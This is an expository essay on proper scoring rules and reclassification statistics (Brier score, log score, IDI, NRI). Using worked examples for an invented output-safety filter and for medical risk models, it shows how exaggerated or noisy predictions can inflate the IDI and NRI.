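The two scores differ most when a forecaster is almost certain and wrong. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of one in a million, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, its maximum, while the log penalty is 13.8. After a forecast of 0, the log penalty is infinite, and so is the average over the whole test set, however good the other predictions are. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

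Two strictly proper scores can therefore disagree about which of two classifiers is better when neither gives the true probabilities. In the invented population, for example, one classifier might give the 200 higher-risk outputs the correct probability of 30% but give the other 800 a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%. An uninformative classifier would give every output the base rate of 10%.

| Classifier | Brier score | Log score |
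|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (5% and 30%) | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| Overconfident about the lower-risk group (0.1% and 30%) | 0.082 | 0.399 |
| Base rate for every output (10%) | 0.090 | 0.325 |

The overconfident classifier is nearly as good as possible under the Brier score but worse than having no information under the log score. The two scores can disagree this much because strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities score best in expectation.

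Which ranking is more useful depends on the decisions. A reviewer with a threshold of 20% would treat the outputs the same whether their predicted risk was 0.1% or 5%. A reviewer who wants to see anything with a risk above 2%, because the possible harm is grave, would miss 40 dangerous outputs if she trusted the overconfident classifier. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that the Brier score averages the loss from decisions evenly over all thresholds, while the log score puts more weight on the extreme ones. This is an argument for using the log score to evaluate a filter against rare and very serious harms, provided the predictions near 0 are meant to be taken literally.

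### Splitting the Brier score

A single number does not show whether a poor Brier score comes from bad ranking or from bad calibration, but the score splits into parts that do. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split in 1973. First, sort the cases into groups with the same prediction. If a group has prediction *p* and an observed event frequency of *o*, the algebra from the proof of propriety gives its mean score as *o*(1 − *o*) + (*p* − *o*)². Averaging over the groups, and writing *b* for the base rate, leads to

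Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of (*o* − *b*)² + average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where each group counts in proportion to its size.

The term *b*(1 − *b*) is the *uncertainty*, which depends on the base rate and is the same for every classifier. The average of (*o* − *b*)² is the *resolution*, which measures how far the groups' event frequencies are from the base rate. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term is the *miscalibration*, often called reliability, although a high value means poor calibration.

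The table applies the split to four classifiers for the invented population. The timid classifier predicts probabilities of 10% and 20% for the two groups, and the one that outputs only flags predicts 0 and 1.

| Classifier | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every output | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| True probabilities | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.080 |
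| Timid (10% and 20%) | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.084 |
| Bare flags (0 and 1) | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

The last three classifiers have the same resolution because they sort the outputs into the same two groups. Changing the probabilities without changing the groups affects only calibration, so making predictions more extreme improves the expected score if they are too moderate but cannot improve it once they are correct.

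The timid classifier has a better score than the base-rate classifier, though only the base-rate classifier is perfectly calibrated, because enough resolution can outweigh a good deal of miscalibration. A low Brier score therefore does not necessarily indicate good calibration, and Hoessly lists the belief that it does among common misconceptions.

In real data, few cases have exactly the same prediction, so analysts usually group similar predictions into bins, and the split then depends somewhat on the bins. Prati and Johari also state the split for isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes and needs no bins chosen in advance.

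### The scaled Brier score

The uncertainty term makes raw Brier scores hard to interpret. A classifier that always predicts the base rate scores 0.25 when half the cases are events, 0.09 when 10% are, and 0.0099 when 1% are. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for a base rate of 1%, but that is the value for 10%.) When one message in 2,000 is an event, it scores 0.0005, which looks excellent even though the classifier uses no information about individual messages.

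The *scaled Brier score* corrects for this:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score of the classifier)/(Brier score of a constant base-rate forecast).

The scaled Brier score is 0 for the base-rate forecast, 1 for a classifier that assigns a probability of 1 to every event and 0 to every non-event, and negative for any classifier that does worse than the base-rate forecast. On any one dataset it ranks classifiers in the same order as the raw score, because every raw score is divided by the same number, the Brier score of the base-rate forecast. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the Brier score is 0.133 and the scaled score is 0.469.

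In the invented population, the true probabilities have a scaled score of 1 − 0.080/0.090 = 0.111, and the bare flags have a scaled score of −1. No classifier can have a higher expected score than 0.111 with the information available, so a score far below 1 does not necessarily mean that a classifier is poor. The discrimination slope of the true probabilities is also 0.111. The two measures are always equal when the predictions are calibrated, but generally differ otherwise.

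A raw Brier score of 0 is suspicious for the same reason. Hoessly argues that it requires every prediction to be exactly 0 or 1 and correct, which in medicine is more likely to indicate an error or overfitting (a model fitted too closely to its data) than a perfect model.

### Thirty-two measures sorted by propriety

Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures that researchers use for medical prediction models and sorted them as follows:

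| Status | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | 10 | Brier score, scaled Brier score, log score, log-likelihood, three R² measures based on the likelihood, expected calibration error and two related calibration indices |
| Semi-proper | 9 | AUC, partial AUC, AUPRC, ratio of observed to expected events, calibration intercept, calibration slope, net benefit, standardised net benefit, expected cost |
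| Improper | 13 | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error, and eleven measures of classification at a threshold, including accuracy, F1 and the true-positive rate |

To illustrate the sorting, they simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 30.4% and a decision threshold of 10%. They wrote the formula that generated the outcomes, so they knew everyone's true probability. They then distorted the probabilities in ten ways. Three of the distortions push predictions away from a chosen point, which is either 10%, the base rate or 50%. A probability below the point shrinks to a tenth of its value, and one above it moves nine-tenths of the way to 1. The table gives the results for 10% and 50%.

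| Measure | True probabilities | Pushed away from 10% | Pushed away from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.442 | 0.232 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.530 | 1.228 | 0.776 |
| AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.096 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.354 | 0.544 | 0.282 |

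The AUC stays the same because neither distortion changes the order of the predictions. Prati and Johari caution that the AUC need not be proper in every setting, but when the outcomes of different cases are independent, as they are here, ranking by the true probabilities gives the highest expected AUC. *Net benefit*, which weighs true positives against false positives at a threshold, stays the same when predictions move away from 10%, because nobody's prediction crosses the threshold. Under a semi-proper measure like these, distorted predictions cannot have a higher expected value than the true probabilities, but they can have the same one.

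Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, nearly doubles when predictions move away from 50%. It gives all errors equal weight, so it is highest when the doctor flags only people whose risk is at least 50%. After the distortion, everyone whose true risk is below 50% has a prediction below 5%, which is under the doctor's threshold of 10%. The false probabilities have in effect raised that threshold to 50%. Accuracy is semi-proper if the threshold is 50%, but that would mean that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation.

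The same thing happens in the invented population with a threshold of 20%. Using the true probabilities flags 200 outputs, 60 of them correctly, and classifies 820 of the 1,000 outputs correctly. The base-rate classifier flags nothing and gets 900 right. Yet someone who chose a 20% threshold would accept up to four false positives for each true positive, and using the true probabilities produces fewer than three.

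F1, which is popular in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of flags that are correct. In the simulation, it rose from 0.500 for the true probabilities to 0.563 when the researchers pushed predictions away from the base rate. F1 also ignores non-events that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so it is neither purely statistical nor a proper measure of the consequences of misclassification. Van Calster and colleagues ask that every measure be at least semi-proper and clearly one of these two types. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, 17 measures meet both requirements, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

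The expected calibration error (ECE) seems to be wrongly classified as strictly proper. In the invented population, the true probabilities and a forecast of 10% for every output are both perfectly calibrated, so the optimum is not unique and the ECE cannot be strictly proper. The simulation could not have revealed this because none of its ten distortions was a constant forecast. In a finite sample, the true probabilities can even have a higher ECE than a constant forecast. Their ECE averaged 0.033 in the simulation, because chance moves the observed frequency in each bin, while a constant forecast of 30.4%, with all 1,000 people in one bin, would average about 0.012. The other two calibration indices are also zero for a constant base-rate forecast, apart from any noise from the smoothing they rely on.

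The NRI is not among the 32, but Van Calster and colleagues reject it as improper as well.

Few machine-learning researchers report proper scores for their classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and the AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score. The language model may have misread some papers, but the gap is large enough that proper scores would still be uncommon after correcting a fair number of errors.

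Flores and colleagues want researchers to use proper scores much more. Van Calster and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They prefer to assess ranking and calibration separately when judging a single model, and they find proper scores most useful for comparing several models on the same data. The disagreement is partly about the task, and the two groups hold similar views on choosing between an old classifier and a new one.

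### Small samples and useless models

Under a proper scoring rule, the true probabilities have the best expected score, but other predictions can score better on a single test set. Hoessly simulated outcomes with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, then scored the true probabilities and a noisy version that was off by up to 0.2 in either direction. With 300 cases, the middle 95% of Brier scores ran from 0.144 to 0.190 for the true probabilities and from 0.156 to 0.203 for the noisy ones. With 1,000 cases, the ranges were narrower but still overlapped.

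The overlap shows that comparing scores from different samples can mislead. But it understates how reliable a comparison on the same sample is, because a sample with many surprising outcomes raises both scores together. By a rough calculation, the noisy forecasts in Hoessly's example would beat the true ones on the same 300 cases only about one time in a hundred.

A classifier can score better than the true probabilities by chance, especially when the sample is small or its probabilities are close to the true ones. On batches of 100 outputs from the invented population, 80 from the lower-risk group and 20 from the higher, the timid classifier has a better Brier score than the true probabilities 16% of the time and ties another 6%. With 1,000 outputs, it has the better score less than 1% of the time. When events are as rare as one in 2,000, even 1,000 cases will often contain none, and the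 classifier that gives the lowest probabilities will then have the better score.

A good score also does not establish that a classifier is worth using. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no statistical measure can establish this, because none accounts for how harmful each of the two kinds of error is. Suppose a reviewer uses the best possible classifier for the invented population to decide which outputs to read. If she reads only those with a risk of 50% or more, she reads none. If she reads those with a risk of 3% or more, she reads all 1,000. She could do either without the classifier. With a threshold of 20%, she reads only 200 outputs, which include 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. The classifier's Brier score is 0.080 in all three cases.

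## How extreme predictions raise reclassification statistics

A developer can raise the IDI and most forms of the NRI by exaggerating a classifier's predictions, even if the original predictions were exactly right. In simulations, Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, found that these statistics could show an improvement over even the model that generated the data, which is the best possible one, without new measurements. To see why, we can fix the true probability of a single case and find the prediction with the best expected result, as with the Brier score.

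### The effect of a single prediction

Take a test set of *n* cases with base rate *b*, large enough that chance hardly affects the share of events. One case has a true probability of *q*, and the developer raises its prediction by *d*. With probability *q* the case is an event. The mean prediction among the *nb* events then rises by *d*/(*nb*), and so does the discrimination slope. With probability 1 − *q* it is a non-event. The mean among the *n*(1 − *b*) non-events then rises by *d*/(*n*(1 − *b*)), and the slope falls by that amount. The expected change in the slope is therefore

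(*d*/*n*) × [*q*/*b* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)] = (1/*n*) × *d*(*q* − *b*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)).

For a whole group of cases with the same *q*, the group's share of the population takes the place of 1/*n*.

The expression is linear in *d* and does not depend on the existing prediction, so a rise from 90% to 91% adds as much as a rise from 30% to 31%. The discrimination slope is therefore highest when the prediction is 1 if *q* is above the base rate, or 0 if *q* is below it. At a base rate of 10%, for example, predicting 100% for an output with an 11% chance of being dangerous maximizes the slope. This makes the discrimination slope improper. The IDI is also improper, because it is the new model's slope minus the old model's, which the new predictions cannot affect.

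The mean absolute error has a similar fault, with one half as the turning point instead of the base rate.

The category-free NRI leads to almost the same formula. If the new model moves a case up, the event component gains 1/(*nb*) when the case is an event, and the non-event component loses 1/(*n*(1 − *b*)) when it is not. The expected change is

(1/*n*) × (*q* − *b*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)),

and a downward move has the same effect with the opposite sign. The size of the move has dropped out, so the smallest possible rise has the full effect. In the invented population of 1,000 outputs, suppose a developer changes the true probabilities of 30% and 5% to 30.001% and 4.999%. The category-free NRI is 0.889, while the expected Brier score gets worse by one ten-billionth.

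*Net Reclassification Index* (2015), a blog post by a statistician, makes this point for any rule that sorts people into a high-risk and a low-risk group. Raising the predictions in the high-risk group and lowering them in the low-risk group, by any amounts, makes the NRI positive, although the old rule was the best possible one and the new rule is strictly worse. The post calls this a silly example and adds that it does not alone prove that the NRI misleads anyone in practice. That depends on how often real models' predictions become more extreme without becoming more informative.

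### Scoring the 1,000 outputs

The old classifier predicts the true probabilities, which are 5% for the 800 lower-risk outputs and 30% for the 200 higher-risk ones. The new classifier sorts the outputs into the same two groups but predicts 0% for the lower-risk group and 100% for the higher-risk group.

| | Old classifier (5% and 30%) | New classifier (0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction, 100 dangerous outputs | (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.30)/100 = 0.200 | (40 × 0 + 60 × 1)/100 = 0.600 |
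| Mean prediction, 900 harmless outputs | (760 × 0.05 + 140 × 0.30)/900 = 0.089 | (760 × 0 + 140 × 1)/900 = 0.156 |
| Discrimination slope | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| IDI | | 0.444 − 0.111 = 0.333 |
| Category-free NRI, event component | | (60 − 40)/100 = 0.200 |
| Category-free NRI, non-event component | | (760 − 140)/900 = 0.689 |
| Category-free NRI | | 0.889 |
| AUC | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | (800 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.30 × 0.70)/1,000 = 0.080 | (40 + 140)/1,000 = 0.180 |
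| Log score (lower is better) | 0.281 | infinite |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18 |

The new classifier is a large improvement according to the reclassification statistics, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.090 scored by a constant prediction of 10%. Its log score is infinite because it assigns 40 dangerous outputs a zero probability of being dangerous. The old and new classifiers have the same AUC.

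Replacing a constant prediction of 10% with the true probabilities adds all the information anyone can have about these outputs, and it gives an IDI of 0.111 and a category-free NRI of 0.889. Replacing the true probabilities with 0 and 1 adds no information, yet it gives the same NRI and three times the IDI.

Successive versions of a model can each achieve a high NRI by making predictions more extreme. A company could release a series of versions that predict 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% for the higher-risk group and slightly lower risks each time for the lower-risk group. Each version would have a category-free NRI of 0.889 over its predecessor. The IDIs would add up to no more than 0.333 over the whole series, because each IDI is the difference between two versions' slopes and the slope cannot exceed 0.444 with these two groups.

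The new classifier's predictions are also too high on average, adding up to 200 dangerous outputs when only 100 are expected. The correction from the original NRI paper rescales predictions to match the observed event rate, which changes them to 0 and 0.5. The slope falls to 0.222, still twice the slope of the true probabilities.

Rescaling does not correct exaggerated predictions that already have the right average. Predictions of 2.5% and 40% average exactly 10% here, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. The discrimination slope is 0.167, which gives an IDI of 0.056, and the category-free NRI is still 0.889. The Brier score worsens only from 0.080 to 0.0825 and the log score from 0.281 to 0.293. An evaluator who checked only the AUC and the average prediction would see no difference between this classifier and the old one.

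*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* equates the IDI with the difference in Brier scores divided by *b*(1 − *b*). If that were always true, the IDI would inherit the properness of the Brier score. But the change from 5% and 30% to 0 and 1 has an IDI of +0.333, while the improvement in the Brier score divided by 0.09 is −1.11. The two agree for calibrated models and can differ in sign for others. A short calculation gives the general relation for any one classifier:

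scaled Brier score = 2 × discrimination slope − (mean squared distance of the predictions from *b*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)).

The scaled Brier score is 0.889 − 1.889 = −1 for the predictions of 0 and 1, and 0.222 − 0.111 = 0.111 for the true probabilities. A larger discrimination slope raises the score for both classifiers, but the score also subtracts a second term that grows as the predictions spread out. The discrimination slope has no such penalty.

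Predictions can be exaggerated even more when events are rare, because calibrated predictions then stay close to 0. Suppose 50 of 100,000 messages are dangerous, and a good classifier picks out 1,000 messages, of which 30, or 3%, are dangerous. If the classifier predicts the true probabilities, its discrimination slope is 0.018. If it instead gives those 1,000 messages a prediction of 1 and the rest a prediction of 0, the slope rises to 0.590. But 970 of the messages given a prediction of 1 are harmless, and the Brier score is about twenty times worse.

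### Two categories and the base-rate exception

With two categories, the NRI is the change in the true-positive rate minus the change in the false-positive rate. Flagging one more case with true probability *q* changes the NRI on average by (1/*n*) × (*q* − *b*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate. This is the same expression as for the category-free NRI, and it does not include the threshold. A classifier therefore gets the highest expected NRI by flagging every case whose true probability is above the base rate and no case below it, whatever threshold the user has chosen.

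Suppose a reviewer sets a threshold of 50% because she wants flags that are at least as likely to be right as wrong. With the true probabilities, she correctly gets no flags, because no output has a risk that high. The classifier that predicts 0 and 1 flags 200 outputs, 60 rightly and 140 wrongly. The NRI is 0.600 − 0.156 = 0.444.

Another reviewer sets the threshold at 3% because the possible harm is serious. With the true probabilities she reads all 1,000 outputs. With the exaggerated ones she reads only 200 and misses 40 dangerous outputs. The true-positive rate falls by 0.400 and the false-positive rate by 0.844, so the NRI is again 0.444. The exaggerated probabilities move both reviewers away from the decisions their thresholds were meant to produce, in opposite directions, but the NRI is large and positive in both cases.

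At thresholds above 5% and up to 30%, both classifiers flag the same 200 outputs, so the NRI is 0. The remaining thresholds make up three-quarters of the range from 0 to 1. The average NRI over the whole range is 0.75 × 0.444 = 0.333, which is the IDI.

The base rate is the one threshold at which exaggeration can never raise the expected two-category NRI, because flagging the cases whose true probabilities are above the base rate already maximizes it. The NRI is therefore semi-proper at this threshold. It is not strictly proper, because the predictions of 0 and 1 produce the same flags at 10% as the true probabilities and so tie with them.

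The weights behind a threshold explain the exception. Someone who flags at a probability of *t* accepts up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives for each true positive. In the NRI, one true positive offsets (1 − *b*)/*b* false positives, whatever the threshold. The two ratios match only when *t* = *b*. In the coronary artery calcium study, the NRI's ratio was 27 to 1, which would have suited a threshold of 3.6%, but the right ratio for the 10% threshold was 9 to 1.

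The weighted NRI of 2011 can remove the mismatch. The user assigns a saving *s*₁ to each event flagged and a saving *s*₂ to each non-event left alone. Flagging a case then has a positive expected value when *q* is greater than *s*₂/(*s*₁ + *s*₂). If the savings make this ratio equal to the threshold, the weighted NRI with two categories is semi-proper at that threshold. For a threshold of 10%, *s*₁ must be nine times *s*₂. With arbitrary savings, the weighted NRI is as improper as the ordinary version.

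Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino (2016), in *Net reclassification index at event rate*, study the base-rate version in detail. They write it as a difference between two numbers, one for each model, and relate each number to known quantities, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the highest *relative utility* at any threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of predictions among events and among non-events. Relative utility is the net benefit a model adds over the better of flagging everything and flagging nothing, divided by the net benefit a perfect classifier would add. For the true probabilities in the invented population, all these quantities are 0.444. They also obtain the base-rate version from the category-free NRI by using a model with no predictors as the old model. That comparison gives 0.889 here, twice 0.444, because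 the category-free NRI counts each case twice, once because its prediction rises and once because it doesn't fall.

Because the base-rate NRI compares models using one number for each, it also can't rank model A above B, B above C and C above A, as the category-free NRI can. But the base rate is seldom the threshold anyone wants. With that threshold, a filter for events that occur once in 2,000 messages would flag every message with a risk above 0.05%, which treats one true positive as worth 1,999 false ones.

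Van Calster and colleagues compared the true probabilities for simulated patients with ten distorted versions at both thresholds. At the decision threshold of 10%, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate was 0.135 for the true probabilities. Six of the distorted versions scored higher, and the best, which moved the probabilities away from the base rate, scored 0.359. Replacing the true probabilities with that version would give an NRI of 0.224. At a threshold equal to the base rate of 30.4%, the true probabilities also scored 0.359, and none of the distorted versions scored higher.

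The mismatch also occurs when researchers recalibrate real models. ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, underestimated risk in the 894 women, so Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it by fitting a logistic regression to its predictions. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 and the AUC stayed the same. But at the 10% threshold, the true-positive rate rose from 95.4% to 98.4% while the false-positive rate rose from 35.7% to 58.5%. An NRI calculated from these rates would be 0.030 − 0.228 = −0.198, a substantial deterioration.

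The recalibrated model flags 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, or about eight unnecessary operations for each necessary one, just within the nine that the threshold allows. The NRI is strongly negative because 49% of these women had cancer, so it gives each additional benign tumour flagged about the same weight as each additional malignant one. The recalibration used the outcomes of the same women, which makes the new Brier score look slightly better than it should but does not change the argument about the threshold. The IDI was +0.016, which agrees with the Brier score here even though the IDI is an improper measure.

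### Three or more categories

Exaggerated predictions can raise the NRI despite a threshold at the base rate if another category is added. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 10% threshold for the two-group population and adds one at 50%. Replacing the true probabilities with the exaggerated predictions moves the 200 higher-risk outputs from the middle category to the top one. No other outputs change category, and the NRI is again 0.444.

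With any number of categories, moving a case to a higher category raises the expected NRI if the case's true probability is above the base rate, and moving it to a lower category does so if the probability is below. The true probabilities therefore maximize the expected NRI only if they already put every case in the top or bottom category, apart from cases exactly at the base rate. This is unlikely when a middle category is used, because people include one when they expect some cases to belong there.

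*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* suggests cut-offs at half the base rate, the base rate and twice the base rate, which are 5%, 10% and 20% when the base rate is 10%. These cut-offs have the same problem. To see their effect, we need a population with more levels of risk, again with 1,000 outputs, 100 of which we expect to be dangerous.

| True probability | Outputs | Expected dangerous | True category | Exaggerated prediction | New category |
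|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 400 | 12 | Below 5% | 1% | Below 5% |
| 6% | 300 | 18 | 5% to 10% | 4% | Below 5% |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 10% to 20% | 25% | 20% or more |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20% or more | 60% | 20% or more |

The exaggerated predictions move every output out of the two middle categories. Among dangerous outputs, 30 move up and 18 move down, and among harmless ones, 282 move down and 170 move up. The NRI is 0.120 + 0.124 = 0.244, while the Brier score worsens from 0.078 to 0.084 and the AUC stays at 0.770. If 10% were the only cut-off, no output would cross a boundary and the NRI would be 0.

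*A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* collected studies that added heart-scan measurements to the Framingham risk score. All 23 studies that reported an NRI used at least two cut-offs, so the base-rate exception applied to none of them, and those with three cut-offs had the largest values. The median of 46 categorical NRIs was 0.249. The invented population showed a gain that large with no new information. Scans of the arteries do carry information about heart disease, so the published values are not necessarily due to overconfidence, but a reader who sees only an NRI of 0.249 cannot rule it out. More than two-thirds of the studies included strong conclusions based on their NRIs.

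### When exaggeration does not work

The predictions have to move in the right direction. Summed over all cases, the IDI is

(covariance of the change in prediction with *q*)/(*b*(1 − *b*)),

and the category-free NRI has the same form, with +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall in place of the change itself. So both statistics go up only if predictions tend to rise more, or more often, where the true probability is higher. Adding the same amount to every prediction changes neither the slope nor the NRI. Random noise that has nothing to do with risk also leaves both at zero on average, as the blog post notes for the NRI, although it makes the predictions worse.

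Pushing predictions away from the wrong point can lower the slope. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the slope of the true probabilities was 0.163. Moving predictions away from the base rate of 30.4% raised it to 0.320, and moving them away from 50% raised it to 0.231. Moving them away from 10% lowered it to 0.140, because predictions for people with a true risk between 10% and 30.4% went up when they should have gone down. Someone who wants to inflate the IDI therefore needs a rough idea of the base rate and a model that ranks reasonably well, and a developer with an existing classifier usually has both.

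Rounding predictions to 0 and 1 is also easier to detect when there are more than two levels of risk. In the population with four levels, rounding at the base rate turns the 15% and 40% risks into 1 and the 3% and 6% risks into 0. The classifier can no longer rank the two levels within each pair, so its AUC falls from 0.770 to 0.722, but the IDI is still 0.312. An evaluator who required that the AUC not fall would reject this classifier but not the one in the table, which exaggerates less and keeps the order.

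### Deliberate and accidental overconfidence

Deliberate inflation requires very little. The developer takes the old classifier's predictions, raises those above the base rate and lowers those below it. This does not require the outcomes of the test cases, so a sealed test set is no defence. Hilden and Gerds contrast the two reclassification statistics with the AUC and the Brier score, with which performance "cannot be accidentally or deliberately inflated". (On a small test set a worse model can still win by luck, as it can under any measure.)

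I doubt that many medical researchers have inflated an NRI on purpose. Accidental inflation is more plausible, and it happens in several ways, which affect some statistics more than others.

A model that fits chance patterns in its training data often gives some predictors too much weight. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues created a similar distortion by giving one of four predictors a coefficient of 0.74 when the correct value was 0.18. The discrimination slope rose from 0.163 to 0.200, although the Brier score worsened from 0.177 to 0.185 and the AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.733. The IDI would therefore have indicated an improvement, even though the model had become worse at both ranking and calibration.

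Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, report that the NRI is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even on a large, independent test set. They link this to the NRI not being a proper scoring rule. *Net Reclassification Index* offers a more specific explanation that starts from the shape of logistic regression.

Logistic regression adds up the predictors' effects on the log-odds scale. A useless marker rarely gets a coefficient of exactly zero, so it shifts each person's log odds up or down at random. The fitting procedure keeps the average prediction in line with the observed event rate, so the changes in predicted probability roughly cancel out at each level of risk. But a prediction of 5% can rise by 20 percentage points and cannot fall by more than 5. For the changes to cancel out, a few large rises must balance many small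 falls, so most low predictions go down. Close to 100%, the pattern reverses and most predictions go up. Rises are therefore more common at higher risks, where events are also more common.

Suppose the marker adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log odds in the two-group population, and the average prediction in each group stays correct. That is a lot of noise for one marker, but it makes the effect visible. About 41% of the lower-risk outputs and 46% of the higher-risk ones get a higher prediction. The category-free NRI is about 0.04. The IDI is 0, since the average change in each group is 0, and the Brier score gets slightly worse. The blog post reports that the NRI for a useless marker averages very close to zero with linear regression, which has no such asymmetry. Even an NRI of zero overstates the value of such a marker, because the marker makes the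 predictions slightly less accurate.

Training on balanced classes can also cause overconfidence. When events are rare, developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of events and non-events to provide enough examples of both. By Bayes' theorem, a classifier that fits such data perfectly gives odds that are too high by a factor of (1 − *b*)/*b* in the original population, where *b* is the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the factor is 9, so a true probability of 5% becomes 32% and a true probability of 30% becomes 79%.

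The statistics now give conflicting results. Predictions rise for every event and every non-event, so the category-free NRI is exactly 0. The discrimination slope nearly doubles, from 0.111 to 0.210, because the higher-risk group rises by more percentage points. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags the 200 higher-risk outputs and the two-category NRI is 0.444. The Brier score is 0.188, about twice that of a constant prediction of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues tested a shift of this kind by multiplying everyone's odds by 2.1. Balanced training at their base rate would have multiplied the odds by 2.3. The discrimination slope rose from 0.163 to 0.182, and the Brier score worsened from 0.177 to 0.200.

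This kind of overconfidence is the easiest to notice and to undo. The average prediction is 42% when only 10% of outputs are dangerous, and a developer who knows both base rates can correct the predictions by dividing their odds by 9. Overfitting usually shrinks as the training set grows. A deliberate exaggeration need not show either sign, because its author can leave the average prediction and the ranking unchanged.

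Ordinary model selection can also favor overconfident classifiers, even when nobody exaggerates predictions on purpose. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a classifier that rank outputs about equally well but differ in how far their predictions spread out, and it keeps the version with the highest IDI over the current classifier. Among versions with the same ranking, the IDI tends to be highest for the one whose predictions lie furthest from the base rate. The team will therefore probably choose an overconfident classifier, and a more overconfident one if it trains two hundred versions.

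## Simulation evidence and the defence of reclassification statistics

The algebra shows that exaggerated predictions can raise the IDI and the NRI, but not how often this problem arises in ordinary research. Simulations are better suited to that question, because whoever writes the program knows which markers carry information. In the simulations by Hilden and Gerds, altered predictions could beat those of the model that had generated the data, and they found the same shortcomings in real cancer data. A sceptic could object that nobody alters a correct model's predictions in practice. That objection doesn't apply to the work of Margaret Pepe, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, and her co-authors, who fitted ordinary regression models, some with useless markers added, and tested them on new people.

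### Four useless markers

The most detailed numbers are in a short 2013 working paper by Pepe, Janes, Kerr and Psaty, whose title begins *Net Reclassification Index*. They used a simulated cohort of 10,000 people with ten years of follow-up for cardiovascular events. Each person had a baseline risk score and five markers, only one of which predicted the events. They fitted three logistic regressions to data from 419 people drawn at random: one with the baseline score alone, one that added the useful marker, and one that added the four useless markers. They then compared the models on the other 9,581 people.

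| | Useful marker added | Four useless markers added |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUC | +0.034 | −0.012 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.690 | 0.129 |
| Two-category NRI, threshold 1% | 0.065 | 0.023 |

Every value in the table is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The useless markers lowered the AUC, as expected, since they only add noise to the predictions, but both versions of the NRI were positive. This result often recurred when Pepe and her co-authors repeated the exercise 100 times with a new training set each time. The category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of the test sets and the two-category NRI in 82%, while the change in AUC was never significantly positive.

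The fitted coefficients suggest where the false gain came from. The second useless marker received a coefficient of −0.57, so each additional unit of a quantity that has nothing to do with heart disease cut a person's predicted odds by 43%. The intercept fell from −4.39 to −4.64, and the coefficient of the baseline score rose from 2.03 to 2.09. If the four markers average about zero, the log odds of a typical person therefore changed by

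0.06 × (baseline score) − 0.25.

This is a fall for anyone with a score below about 4, but a smaller one at higher scores. Predictions therefore fell less often among people with high scores, who have events more often, and that is enough to make the category-free NRI positive.

The 1% threshold probably explains why the two-category version did even worse. If about a tenth of the people had events, as in a very similar population that Pepe used a year later, a true risk of 2% is far below the base rate. Moving people with that risk below the threshold therefore raises the NRI on average, even though a doctor who acts at 1% would want them flagged. Noise spreads the predictions out, so more of them fall below 1%.

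### Why new data do not remove the fault

The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* reports that almost everyone except Pepe had assumed an independent test set would remove the bias, as it does for other measures. The assumption is natural, because a model looks too good on its training data when it has fitted chance patterns that new people do not share.

But the NRI also improves when predictions move away from the base rate in the right direction, and the old predictors already indicate that direction. The model moves predictions for new people in the same way, so using a test set cannot reveal that the gain is false.

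Pepe and colleagues, this time including Hilden and Gerds, proved that the NRI is positive for one incorrect risk function that includes an uninformative marker. A short argument shows why such functions exist. Suppose that the old predictions are correct and that the new marker is useless. Among people with the same old prediction *p*, events and non-events then have the same chance of moving up, which we can call *u*(*p*). If everyone's prediction changes at least slightly,

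category-free NRI = 2 × [(mean of *u* among events) − (mean of *u* among non-events)].

Events have higher old predictions on average, so if *u* increases with *p*, the NRI is positive even when the marker has little or nothing to do with the outcome.

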